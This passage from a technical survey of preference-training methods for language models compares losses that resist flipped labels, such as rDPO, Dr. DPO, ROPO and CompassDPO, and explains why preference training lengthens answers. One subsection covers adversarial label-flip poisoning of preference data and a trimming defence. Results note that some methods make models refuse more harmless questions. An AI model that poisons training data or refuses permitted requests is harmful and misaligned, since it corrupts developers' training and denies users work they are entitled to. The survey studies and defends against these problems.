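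Even then, a symmetric loss recovers only the order of the responses. If a share q of the labels favours A, the average loss is (2q − 1)ℓ(m) + (1 − q)K, where m is now A's reward minus B's. For any q above one half, training therefore minimises ℓ(m). The sigmoid loss keeps falling as m grows, whether 51% or 99% of the labels favour A, so the margins in the two cases differ only because training is limited or parameters are shared. The symmetric loss thus discards the strength of the preference, which rDPO keeps and which is needed to balance a response's advantage against the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

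Nishimori and colleagues trained small image networks as reward models on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit usually won. With 40% of the labels flipped, the logistic loss ranked 58.3% of test pairs correctly, the unhinged loss 61.6% and the sigmoid loss 68.8%. On labels without added flips, the unhinged loss ranked 77.7% correctly and the logistic loss 89.8%. Satisfying the symmetry condition is evidently not enough for good results on a finite dataset.

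### Modelling the flip inside the likelihood

The most recent correction also fades on contradicted labels, but it derives the fading from a flip rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, work out how flips distort the margin that an ideal model would learn, invert the distortion and put the result into the DPO loss. They arrive at

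−log[(e^m + a)/(e^m + 1)], where a = ε/(1 − ε).

Apart from a constant, this is −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], the negative log-probability of the recorded label when flips are possible. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had given the same expression in 2024. They showed that cDPO's loss is an upper bound on it, and rejected both losses as biased because neither equals the DPO loss on correct labels when averaged over the random flips. Wang and colleagues call it unbiased because it is lowest at the correct margin. Both descriptions are accurate, since they use different definitions of bias. With many labels per pair, the loss has the same target as rDPO, σ(m) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), whenever that value lies between 0 and 1.

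Wang and colleagues' loss weights each comparison's gradient by σ(−m) minus the probability that its label is flipped, given the policy's current margin m. cDPO subtracts the same ε for every comparison. At m = −3 and ε = 0.2, the probability of a flip is 83%, so Wang and colleagues' loss gives a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.95 under DPO.

The table compares the losses at ε = 0.2. The last column assumes a pair with many labels, where A's true share is 70% and its observed share is 62%.

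| Loss | Weight at m = −3 | Weight at m = 0 | Weight at m = 3 | Target margin, one label | Target margin, many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | Infinite | 0.49 |
| cDPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 | None; the loss is unbounded | 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 | Infinite | 0.85 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Infinite | Infinite |

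Wang and colleagues recommend a high value of a, specifically a = 0.8, which amounts to assuming a flip rate of 44%. They prove that the loss still has the correct optimum if the assumed rate is higher than the true one. The proof relies on an assumption they make throughout, that every clean preference is certain. The correct margin is then infinite for every pair, so overstating ε cannot raise the target any further.

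When annotators honestly disagree, overstating the rate of flipped labels changes the answer. With an assumed rate of 44%, every pair on which more than 56% of the labels agree has an infinite target. This preserves the order of the responses, as Wang and colleagues also prove, but loses the strength of the preference. As a approaches 1, their loss approaches the sigmoid loss, up to scale. The two are already close at the recommended setting of a = 0.8, so the loss there is almost symmetric.

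### Later comparisons of the corrections

Two later sets of experiments gave conflicting results on whether rDPO helps. Both used small models and flipped 40% of the labels. Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate, while Wang and colleagues tuned each method. The last column shows results for each team's own loss. Win rates are comparable only within a row, because the teams used different judges and opponents.

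| Experiment with 40% flips | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Sigmoid loss or Wang and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues, HH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback, same model | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 60.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, HH, Llama-3.2-3B | 69.8 | 70.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, TL;DR, Llama-3.2-3B | 56.1 | 57.0 | 77.3 | 77.2 |
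| Wang and colleagues, HH, Qwen-3-1.7B | 58.2 | 59.3 | 68.1 | 73.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, TL;DR, Qwen-3-1.7B | 54.5 | 51.9 | 70.2 | 71.3 |

The length of training may explain much of the difference. Nishimori and colleagues made one pass over 20,000 comparisons, while Wang and colleagues made three passes over their data. Early in training all margins are small, so DPO's weights are all close to 0.5, and rDPO's constant does little more than scale up the whole gradient. DPO concentrates on the labels that contradict the policy only after the margins have spread out, so rDPO's more even weights can't make much difference before then.

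That would also mean that some of rDPO's gain in the longer runs comes from preventing overfitting rather than from a correct model of the noise. The results without injected flips also suggest this. On TL;DR with Llama-3.2-3B, rDPO won 85.9% of comparisons and DPO won 72.2%, but IPO, which uses no flip rate, won 86.5%.

Label smoothing has the weakest record. cDPO did worse than plain DPO in both of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments, and in the later experiments its results ranged from about one point better than plain DPO's to almost three points worse. Smoothing did improve the reward model on IMDb, and this raised the mean reward under PPO from 0.78 to 0.87.

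The sigmoid loss beat DPO on both of Nishimori and colleagues' datasets at every flip rate they tried. However, about half of its advantage at 40% flips was already present with no injected flips. Natural errors in the labels could explain this, but so could a benefit of the loss unrelated to noise. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method against a sigmoid loss, so their results don't show whether their likelihood does better than the simpler function it resembles.

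Their average advantage over rDPO is also modest in places, at 1.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 4.9 points for Qwen-3-1.7B. The advantage was clearer for reward models, which they tested by using each one to pick the best of 20 responses. Compared with an uncorrected reward model, rDPO's correction raised the average win rate by 0.2 points with Llama and 2 points with Qwen, while their own loss raised it by 3.9 and 6.2 points.

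GPT-5 judged all of these tests. Wang and colleagues also asked three people to judge responses to 100 prompts for Qwen on HH with 40% of labels flipped. Their loss led DPO on those prompts by 9 points according to GPT-5 and by 5 points according to the people.

### Estimating the rate, and the cost of a wrong value

In practice the developer has to supply ε. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's popular library of training methods lists both cDPO and rDPO, for which users can set ε to any value between 0 and 0.5.

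The labels alone do not determine the flip rate. A share of 62% for response A could come from a true share of 70% with 20% flips, 65% with 10% flips or 62% with none. Repeated labels give an upper limit, because expected agreement cannot exceed 1 − ε when labels flip at random at rate ε. If annotators reliably agree 95% of the time on some pairs, the flip rate cannot exceed 5%. A developer can also include pairs with an obvious right answer and count the mistakes, though this assumes that annotators are as careless on hard pairs as on easy ones.

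Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means training with several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out comparisons. Held-out labels are noisy too, but random flips don't change which model scores best, because a model that ranks a share A of clean comparisons correctly will agree with ε + (1 − 2ε)A of the noisy labels.

However, accuracy is a poor way to estimate ε. With enough data, rDPO ranks the responses the same way for any assumed rate below one half, so differences in accuracy come from training on a limited dataset. The value of 0.1 that worked best on HH is a good training setting for those models, but it doesn't measure the noise in HH.

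*RE-PO* replaces the fixed rate with an estimate of how likely each label is to be correct. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that here alternates between updating these estimates and refitting the model. The estimates depend on how the model ranks the responses, so a model that ranks them wrongly can give correct labels a low probability of being correct.

The cost of a wrong value is easiest to see in rDPO's target margins. In this table the true flip rate is 0.2.

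| Rate given to rDPO | Target margin if 70% truly prefer A | Target margin if 99% truly prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.49 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.88 |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.85 | 4.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.39 | None; the loss is unbounded |
| 0.4 | None; the loss is unbounded | None; the loss is unbounded |

If the assumed flip rate is too low, part of the shrinkage remains. A rate that is too high is more dangerous because it can remove the loss's minimum, starting with the clearest preferences. For the pair with 99% agreement, this happens at any assumed rate above 0.206. Wang and colleagues' loss has the same finite targets, but when the target becomes infinite, its gradient shrinks towards zero, whereas rDPO's approaches a nonzero constant. Their loss is therefore safer when ε is uncertain.

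Wang and colleagues warn that a badly chosen flip rate can make cDPO or rDPO perform worse than no correction. Searching over three rates did not always prevent this. In their tests on UltraFeedback, rDPO lowered a Llama-3.1-8B reward model's win rate from 68.9% to 63.6%, although it raised Qwen-3-8B's from 54.3% to 63.9%.

### Why one flip rate cannot describe a confound

All of these corrections assume that most labels are correct. For any assumed flip rate ε below one half, rDPO's estimate of the true preference share stays on the same side of one half as the observed share. If a confound has led most labels to favour the worse answer, rDPO will still favour that answer for every such ε.

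For the earlier pair, careful readers prefer the longer answer 40% of the time, but the observed share is 58%. Correcting for flipped labels moves the estimate further from 40%, and the error grows with the assumed flip rate. A rate of 0.1 gives an estimate of 60%, and a rate of 0.4 gives 90%.

A correction that works needs two rates, because length reverses 30% of the labels that should have favoured the shorter answer and none of those that should have favoured the longer one. Writing e_S and e_L for these two rates, the observed share is q = (1 − e_L)p + e_S(1 − p), which gives

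p = (q − e_S)/(1 − e_S − e_L) = (0.58 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.4.

This recovers the true preference, but it requires knowing which answer is longer and how often annotators choose by length, which a single ε does not specify.

Letting the flip rate vary between comparisons solves only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues extend their guarantee to varying rates, as long as the assumed rate is below one half and no lower than any of the actual rates. They tested this by flipping more labels on pairs with similar reward scores. With an average of 40% of labels flipped on HH, Qwen-3-1.7B won 68.0% of comparisons when trained with their loss, 63.7% with rDPO and 56.4% with DPO.

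Those flips fell mainly on close pairs and did not favour any property of the responses. The guarantee also assumes that clean preferences are certain. If all careful readers preferred the shorter answer, that answer would keep 70% of the labels despite the confound, and the method would learn the right order. If only 60% preferred it, its share would be 42% and the method would learn the wrong order.

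Cross-validation does not detect this failure because held-out labels from the same annotators contain the same confound. A policy that has learned to favour long answers therefore scores better on them than one that has not.

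## Limiting the influence of suspect comparisons

Developers rarely know the flip rate that some corrections need. Several methods instead use the policy's margins to reduce the weight of comparisons on which the policy and the label disagree. They assume that a label with a high loss is probably wrong.

As before, m is the margin under the recorded label, L(m) = −log σ(m) is the DPO loss, and DPO gives each comparison the gradient weight σ(−m).

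### Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed Dr. DPO, which replaces the average DPO loss with

−β′ log( average of exp(−L(m)/β′) ).

A comparison's gradient weight is then σ(−m) · exp(−L(m)/β′), divided by the batch average of the exponential. The exponential shrinks as the loss grows, so a small β′ strongly suppresses high-loss comparisons. A very large β′ reduces the method to ordinary DPO.

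At the recommended β′ = 1, exp(−L(m)) equals σ(m), so Dr. DPO maximises the average of σ(m) over the whole dataset. This is the same as minimising the average of σ(−m), the sigmoid loss, which Nishimori and colleagues showed to be unaffected by random flips. At this setting, Dr. DPO is therefore also unaffected by random flips and, like the sigmoid loss, does not account for how strong a preference is. For a pair with many labels, a β′ above 1 multiplies DPO's target margin by β′/(β′ − 1). The target doubles at β′ = 2 and becomes infinite at β′ = 1.

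Dr. DPO takes its name from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the least favourable data distribution within a set distance of the dataset. But Wu and colleagues maximise the log-likelihood where a worst-case method would maximise the loss, so Dr. DPO uses the most favourable distribution. In their example, two comparisons have losses of 0.1 and 1.0. With β′ = 0.1, Dr. DPO gives them weights of about 2 and 0, whereas a worst-case method would give the second more weight.

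Wu and colleagues also state that, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss under a distribution near the dataset. That can't hold for every such distribution, because the dataset itself is one, and on it the DPO loss is never lower than the Dr. DPO loss. The link with the sigmoid loss better explains why the method works.

The Dr. DPO paper tests the method on Anthropic's HH dataset with Pythia-2.8B, a small model from 2023. With the original training labels, Dr. DPO ranked 66.2% of test pairs as labelled, compared with 63.6% for DPO. With 40% of the training labels randomly flipped, the figures were 58.8% and 55.2%. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred Dr. DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen ones in 56.7% of cases without added flips and 61.7% with 40% flipped. Random flips only remove information, so this increase more likely comes from chance or the evaluation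 than from the flips.

### ROPO

Liang and colleagues built their method, ROPO, around a mixture of the DPO loss and the sigmoid loss:

[4α/(1 + α)²] · [L(m) + ασ(−m)].

The gradient weight is [4α/(1 + α)²] · σ(−m) · [1 + ασ(m)]. With α = 14, the paper's usual setting, the sigmoid loss dominates. The small DPO part makes the weight of a strongly contradicted label level off at about 0.25 instead of falling to zero.

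ROPO alternates training with filtering, without using another model. Each filtering step discards the 20% of comparisons with the highest loss. The policy then generates new responses to the prompts from those comparisons. ROPO pairs these with the original responses, labels the originals as better, and adds the lowest-loss pair for each prompt to the training data.

Liang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered ROPO's win rate by at most 3.4 points and DPO's by up to 21.6. They describe filtering as the most effective part of the method, but the new loss helped more when they trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped. The loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering added 1.7 points, and the new responses lowered it by 0.4. Without added flips, the new loss alone lowered the win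 rate from 90.6% to 89.2%.

### CompassDPO

*CompassDPO*, originally called wDPO, starts from the observation that a few comparisons can dominate DPO late in training. Suppose 5% of comparisons have a margin of −2 and the rest have a margin of 2. If their gradients are otherwise equal in size, the 5% contribute almost three times as much squared gradient as the others combined.

The method makes two adjustments in each batch:

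- **Direction.** Reversing a label changes its loss from L(m) to L(−m), a saving of −m when m is negative. CompassDPO selects the few comparisons with the largest savings and replaces their loss with (1 − w)L(m) + wL(−m), where w is at most 1 and averages at most 0.3 over the batch. This adjustment begins after the first 30% of training.
- **Magnitude.** CompassDPO then takes the 70th percentile of the batch's losses as a cap, τ. It replaces each loss ℓ above the cap with (1 − λ)ℓ + λτ, where λ grows with the excess over the cap and is at most 1.

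The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, and flipped up to 30% of the training labels. The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of cases in which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's response safer than the dataset's chosen one. The second is the percentage of responses to test prompts that a safety classifier, MD-Judge, labelled unsafe.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
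|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 / 57.1 | 45.1 / 60.8 | 43.2 / 66.3 | 41.8 / 69.1 |
| rDPO | 46.5 / 57.8 | 46.3 / 59.0 | 44.1 / 60.9 | 43.0 / 65.7 |
| cDPO | 45.3 / 60.3 | 44.4 / 66.2 | 43.9 / 67.0 | 42.7 / 71.3 |
| IPO | 45.3 / 61.7 | 43.6 / 62.5 | 43.4 / 65.9 | 42.2 / 68.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 / 17.0 | 56.6 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 24.6 | 52.9 / 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 / 13.0 | 58.2 / 17.0 | 56.5 / 18.9 | 55.1 / 22.1 |

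CompassDPO leads throughout, but most of its advantage over DPO is present without the added label flips. Its lead in win rate is 15.7 points without them and 13.3 points when 30% of the preference labels are flipped. Even without added flips, DPO improved little on the untrained model, which already won 40.2% of comparisons. CompassDPO's lead on unsafe responses, however, grows with noise, from 44 points to 47.

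The researchers trained the other backbones only without flips, and these show smaller gaps. With Llama-3.2-3B, win rates were 73.7% for DPO, 81.3% for rDPO, 83.8% for Dr. DPO and 85.5% for CompassDPO. Some of the gain in safety comes with extra caution. On difficult but harmless questions, CompassDPO refused more often than DPO, though less often than Dr. DPO. When the researchers trained the same model on helpfulness labels, CompassDPO won 81.3% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 80.8% and DPO 78.1%.

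### PORT

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, apply a similar idea to tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a response. A bad response can contain good passages, so they weight each position in the text separately. The margin is normally β times a sum over positions t of the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' log-ratios. PORT multiplies each term by

γ · exp(−ρ(F_rejected − F_chosen)),

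where F is the rank, from 0 to 1, of a token's probability among all the tokens in the batch. A position counts for less if the policy finds the rejected token much more probable than the chosen one.

With the published settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, the weights can range only from about 1.1 to 2.0, so the least trusted position still has more than half the influence of the most trusted. PORT also compares tokens only by position, although two responses may cover different things by the twentieth word.

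On HH with 20% of labels flipped, PORT's win rate was 68.5%, compared with 59.3% for DPO. With 40% flipped, the rates were 65.9% and 53.4%. But weights of around 1.5 also act like a larger β, so token-level differences may not account for all of this gain.

### The weights in one batch

The following batch of five comparisons, from a policy partway through training, shows how the main losses weight different comparisons. Three of the labels are correct, including one on a hard comparison that the policy still gets wrong. The fourth label was flipped at random. In the fifth comparison, the annotator chose a worse answer because it was longer, and the policy has already learned to favour long answers.

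The table gives each comparison's share of the total gradient weight, ignoring signs. The CompassDPO column applies after warm-up, with the cap and the mixing weights treated as constants.

| Comparison | Margin | DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | ROPO's loss, α = 14 | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct label | 3 | 2% | 8% | 7% | 10% |
| Ordinary, correct label | 1 | 13% | 33% | 29% | 55% |
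| Hard, correct label | −1 | 34% | 33% | 34% | 0% |
| Random flip | −3 | 45% | 8% | 15% | 10%, in the opposite direction |
| Wrong label that follows length | 2 | 6% | 18% | 15% | 25% |

All three alternatives greatly reduce the influence of the flipped label. ROPO's filter would then remove the label, because it has the highest loss of the five.

CompassDPO reverses the flipped comparison. Doing so lowers the loss by 3 units, whereas reversing the hard comparison would lower it by 1, so the selection rule gives the flip the full mixing weight of 1. The hard comparison then has the highest remaining loss, and the cap removes its gradient entirely. Both adjustments reach their limits here, although the paper describes them as soft. Larger batches don't prevent this, since the capping budget grows with the batch.

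Lowering β′ similarly makes Dr. DPO discount high-loss comparisons more heavily. At β′ = 0.5, the flip's share falls below 1%, but the hard comparison's share also halves, to 16%. The share of the wrong label that follows length rises to 28%, five times what it is under DPO.

### When a high loss does not mean a wrong label

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin m is zero and the loss carries no information about the labels. Zhu and colleagues find that, when labels flip at a constant rate ε, their condition for reweighting to help requires ε to exceed the average of σ(−m). That average starts at one half, so a flip rate below one half cannot meet the condition. They argue that down-weighting a comparison then removes more clean signal than noise. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though experiments with CompassDPO agree with it. Without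 the warm-up, the method could do worse than plain DPO.

Even a well-trained policy gives some correct labels a high loss. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random and the margins match the clean preferences, a label with a margin of −3 has an 83% chance of being flipped. At a margin of −1 the chance is 40%, so most of those labels are correct.

Liang and colleagues show that, under DPO, loss may reliably separate clean labels from flipped ones only when the policy is close to its optimum. If 60% of people prefer the chosen response in each pair and 30% of labels flip, the policy's preference probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their optimum to guarantee that a clean label has a lower loss than a flipped one. The corresponding limit for the sigmoid loss is 50 points, because its optimum is a probability of 0 or 1 and the policy only has to be on the correct side of one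 half.

DPO's loss and ROPO's rank comparisons identically for a fixed policy, because both fall as the margin rises. Any improvement in filtering therefore has to come from how the loss shapes the policy during training. In Llama-2-7B trained on TL;DR, flipped labels made up about 34% of the fifth of comparisons with the highest losses under DPO, and 60% under ROPO. Discarding that fifth under ROPO would have removed four unflipped labels for every six flipped ones. If 20% of the dataset had been flipped, such a filter would halve the rate among the remaining comparisons to 10%. It would also discard unflipped labels amounting to 8% of the dataset, though some of those could be natural mistakes.

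Other evidence also suggests that the high-loss group contains useful comparisons. When the CompassDPO researchers removed the whole group instead of capping its losses, the model was slightly safer on a few measures, but it scored lower on tests of knowledge and conversation and refused more harmless requests. Zhu and colleagues split 128 HH comparisons by how well the starting model separated the two responses. PORT learned the poorly separated half more slowly, but a reward model still agreed with the original labels on 59% of that half, compared with 83% of the other half.

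CompassDPO's reversals look more accurate, perhaps because they are rare. With Llama-3.2-3B, the method gave a nonzero mixing weight to 1,469 comparisons, about 5% of the training set. In 90% of these, a separate reward model gave the rejected response the higher score. This supports the choice of comparisons, though the reward model could share some of the policy's biases.

Shared bias is a more serious problem when a confound influences the labels. Once the policy has learned the confound, wrong labels that follow it have a low loss, and correct labels that oppose it have a high loss. In the earlier pair, length produced a misleading 58% majority for the longer answer, and the other 42% of the labels all came from careful reading.

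If the policy prefers the longer answer and a filter removes the 20% of labels with the highest loss, every label it removes favours the shorter answer. The share for the longer answer rises from 58% to 72.5%, and DPO's target margin in its favour rises from 0.32 to 0.97. Down-weighting also tends to raise the target. Dr. DPO, for example, doubles the original target at β′ = 2 and makes it infinite at β′ = 1. The average loss falls after filtering, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign of cleaner data.

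The experiments on these methods flip labels at random or mostly on close pairs, so they do not test for this failure. The methods' success against such flips is not evidence that they would help with length.

### Flips chosen by an adversary

An adversary who can alter some labels may choose the ones that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies this threat for log-linear policies, the class used in Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem on rDPO. The paper's defence does not rely on the loss.

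For a log-linear policy, reversing a label changes that comparison's gradient by βv, where v is the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses. The change is the same at every stage of training, and its size, β‖v‖, does not depend on which response the label favours. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much each flip could change the gradient. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the largest β‖v‖ and trains on the rest. The developer has to know or guess K, an upper limit on the number of flipped labels.

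Let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K largest scores β‖v‖, and t the largest score that remains after trimming. Yang and colleagues prove that, whichever K or fewer labels the adversary flips, the gradient on the trimmed data differs from the gradient on the full clean dataset by at most

(S + Kt)/N + Kt/(N − K).

The first part limits the error from discarding good comparisons, and the second limits the effect of flipped comparisons that remain after trimming. If training also stays within a bounded region and the remaining features vary in every direction that training uses, the policy's parameters stay within a fixed distance of those from training on clean data, however long training lasts. That distance is the gradient bound divided by a measure of the loss's curvature. Yang and colleagues warn that this measure can be very small.

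This formula does not show that trimming helps. Without any defence, K flips can change DPO's average gradient by at most S/N, which is never more than the bound for Trim-K. A tighter version of the theorem uses the actual error from trimming and gives Trim-K the better guarantee only if that error is small, which requires the discarded comparisons to resemble the rest in their effect on training. Yang and colleagues state that their theorem does not rank the methods. In their experiments, trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-scoring comparisons. They also propose a version that reduces the weight of these comparisons gradually, which keeps more of the clean data.

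### DPO-PRO and graded labels

Some methods use the strength of a preference instead of trying to identify wrong labels. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes DPO-PRO, which needs an estimate q of the probability that annotators prefer response A. The estimate can come from several people's votes, repeated queries to an AI judge, or a reward model.

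DPO-PRO is a true worst-case method, but it considers errors only in q. Kim and colleagues argue that earlier methods of this kind are too cautious because they also guard against changes in the prompts and responses. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead aims to prepare a policy for people whose preferences differ from those of the original annotators, and trains it against a set of possible preference models.

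In DPO-PRO, the worst-case probability p can be any value between 0 and 1 that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q),

where ρ sets the amount of caution. The loss is highest when p moves as far as possible against the policy's current preference, by √(ρq(1 − q)) unless it reaches 0 or 1 first. Because L(−m) − L(m) = m, putting this p into the DPO loss simply adds the penalty

√(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|.

The penalty discourages large margins, most strongly when annotators are evenly divided. With ρ = 0.1, the target margin for a pair with 90% agreement is 1.42, compared with 2.20 for DPO. At 70% agreement, it is 0.22, compared with 0.85. If A's share is between 35% and 65%, the target is zero, and the policy learns no preference between the two responses beyond the reference policy's.

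DPO-PRO does little about an isolated wrong label. With one label per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with a slightly lower value, but when the policy contradicts a label, the worst case moves towards the label. With a value of 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, the random flip in the batch above would have a weight of 0.95, the same as under DPO.

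Kim and colleagues report that DPO-PRO was more robust than existing DPO variants. In their test on UltraFeedback, they trained on probabilities from a reward model and simulated noise by mixing these with the reversed probabilities. This is easier than learning from single flipped labels, because every pair still shows how divided the annotators would be.

DPO-PRO can help with a weak confound. At ρ = 0.1, the pair with a misleading 58% majority has a target of zero, so the policy does not learn the wrong order. However, the target is also zero when a 58% majority is correct, and the policy would still learn the wrong order from a stronger confound.

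Reward-model distillation also replaces single labels with graded ones. The developer first trains a reward model on the comparisons, then trains the policy to match it by minimising (m − Δr)², where Δr is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The target is finite as long as the rewards are, which restores some of the regularisation that DPO lost by dropping the reward model. One mistaken label also matters less if the reward model has been trained on many similar comparisons. However, a confound does not average out across comparisons, so if the reward model gives a bonus for length, Δr includes that bonus and the policy learns it.

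## Why preference training makes answers longer

Researchers have studied length more than any other confound, and many language models write longer answers after preference training. This is partly because annotators choose the longer response slightly more often, and training turns this slight preference into a much larger change in the model's answers. The DPO loss also contributes because it sums log-ratios over tokens, which makes the margin depend partly on how many tokens each response has.

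### A small gap in the data

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the lengths of responses in two datasets of human comparisons. In HH, the chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps of 5% and 8% are small compared with the standard deviation of length, which is about 74 tokens in HH and 14 in TL;DR.

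A model that imitated the chosen responses would therefore write answers only slightly longer than the average response in the data. Answers from preference-trained models often exceed that average by much more.

### How early reward models exaggerated it

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the problem in the older pipeline, which uses a separate reward model and PPO, with Llama-7B models. Their three datasets were WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to questions; Stack, in which upvotes on technical answers served as labels; and RLCD, a set of automatically generated dialogues. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared the model's outputs from before and after PPO.

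| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

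On WebGPT, always picking the longer response predicts human preferences barely better than guessing, yet the reward model's scores correlated closely with length. When Singhal and colleagues compared only outputs of similar length, almost all of the gain in reward disappeared. Few outputs from before and after PPO were similar in length, but in a run with a stronger KL penalty, which lengthened outputs much less, the same comparison still left only 15% of the gain. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only closeness to a target length, and the win rates hardly changed.

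They tracked the reward model's margin on each comparison during training to find out how a weak pattern in the labels became a strong one in the rewards. Most margins stayed near zero, which means the model learned little from most of the data. Length could explain most of its few confident predictions, and when those were wrong, the model had usually favoured the longer response. Length dominated these predictions because it is an easy feature to learn.

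The fact that longer responses win more often overall in the data is only part of the explanation. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons from RLCD until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every difference in length, but the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found weaker correlations on HH, between 0.18 and 0.39 depending on the model. PPO lengthened Alpaca's outputs by 34%, LLaMA's by 7% and BLOOMZ's by 2%. Shen and colleagues proposed a second, smaller reward model to absorb the influence of length.

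### Amplification under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Park and colleagues found that it lengthens answers too. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH and TL;DR with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each model. On average, the answers were about twice as long as the responses in the data, and they were longer at smaller values of β.

A rough calculation shows why β matters so much. Suppose that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy and that their rewards, r_A and r_B, are close. The Bradley-Terry probability of preferring A is then about ½ + (r_A − r_B)/4. With this probability, the average gap in length between chosen and rejected responses is roughly the covariance of length and reward, a measure of how far the two rise together. The best policy for the reward is π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, and its average length exceeds the reference policy's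 by roughly the same covariance divided by β. Therefore

increase in average length ≈ (chosen length − rejected length)/β.

For the gap of 3.9 tokens in HH, the formula gives an increase of 8 tokens at β = 0.5, 39 at β = 0.1 and 78 at β = 0.05. An increase of 78 tokens would double the length of a typical HH response. For TL;DR, where summaries average about 37 tokens, the increases are 5, 27 and 54. These are first approximations, especially rough when the increase is large, but they show that a policy can fit its objective correctly and still turn a gap of a few tokens into an obvious change in length. The same happens if the longer responses really are better, because the calculation does not depend on why reward and length rise together.

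Park and colleagues instead attribute the lengthening to extrapolation beyond the training distribution. The DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so they reason that any excess length must come from that reward. The comparisons constrain the reward only on responses like those in the dataset, so it may be badly wrong on longer ones.

To test this, they measured how well length predicts the implicit reward. Length had little or no relationship with the reward on the dataset's responses, but explained 30–46% of its variation on the policy's own answers.

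This contrast fits the extrapolation account, but part of it would arise anyway. The implicit reward is β times the sum of per-token log-ratios. In text the policy generates, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so the sum tends to grow with length. In text the reference policy generates, the expected log-ratio cannot be positive. So even a policy that had learned nothing about length would tend to show a positive relationship between implicit reward and length on its own answers, and a flat or negative one on text like the reference policy's.

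Measurements taken during training give separate evidence that DPO learns length early. In a run on HH with β = 0.1, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass over the data. The win rate peaked at the same point, while length and the KL divergence kept growing. With a length penalty in the loss, length barely rose at first and the win rate improved throughout the two passes. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly raises the win rate by making answers longer, which the GPT-4 judge also favours, and then fails to learn subtler features of quality.

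### Adding up tokens

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that some of the lengthening comes from the loss itself, because DPO's margin sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in each response. Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.06, and the rejected one has 200 tokens with an average of 0.04. The sums are 6 and 8, so with β at 0.1 the margin is −0.2. The rejected response scores higher, even though the policy has raised the chosen response's probability more per token.

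According to Lu and colleagues, DPO overestimates the reward of long chosen responses and underestimates that of short ones, so the long ones contribute more to training. That conclusion is doubtful. DPO gives more weight to comparisons with a low margin, so underestimating the reward of a short chosen response raises the comparison's weight. The direction of the error also depends on the sign of the log-ratios. If the averages in the example were −0.04 and −0.06, the sums would be −4 and −12, and the margin would favour the shorter response too much.

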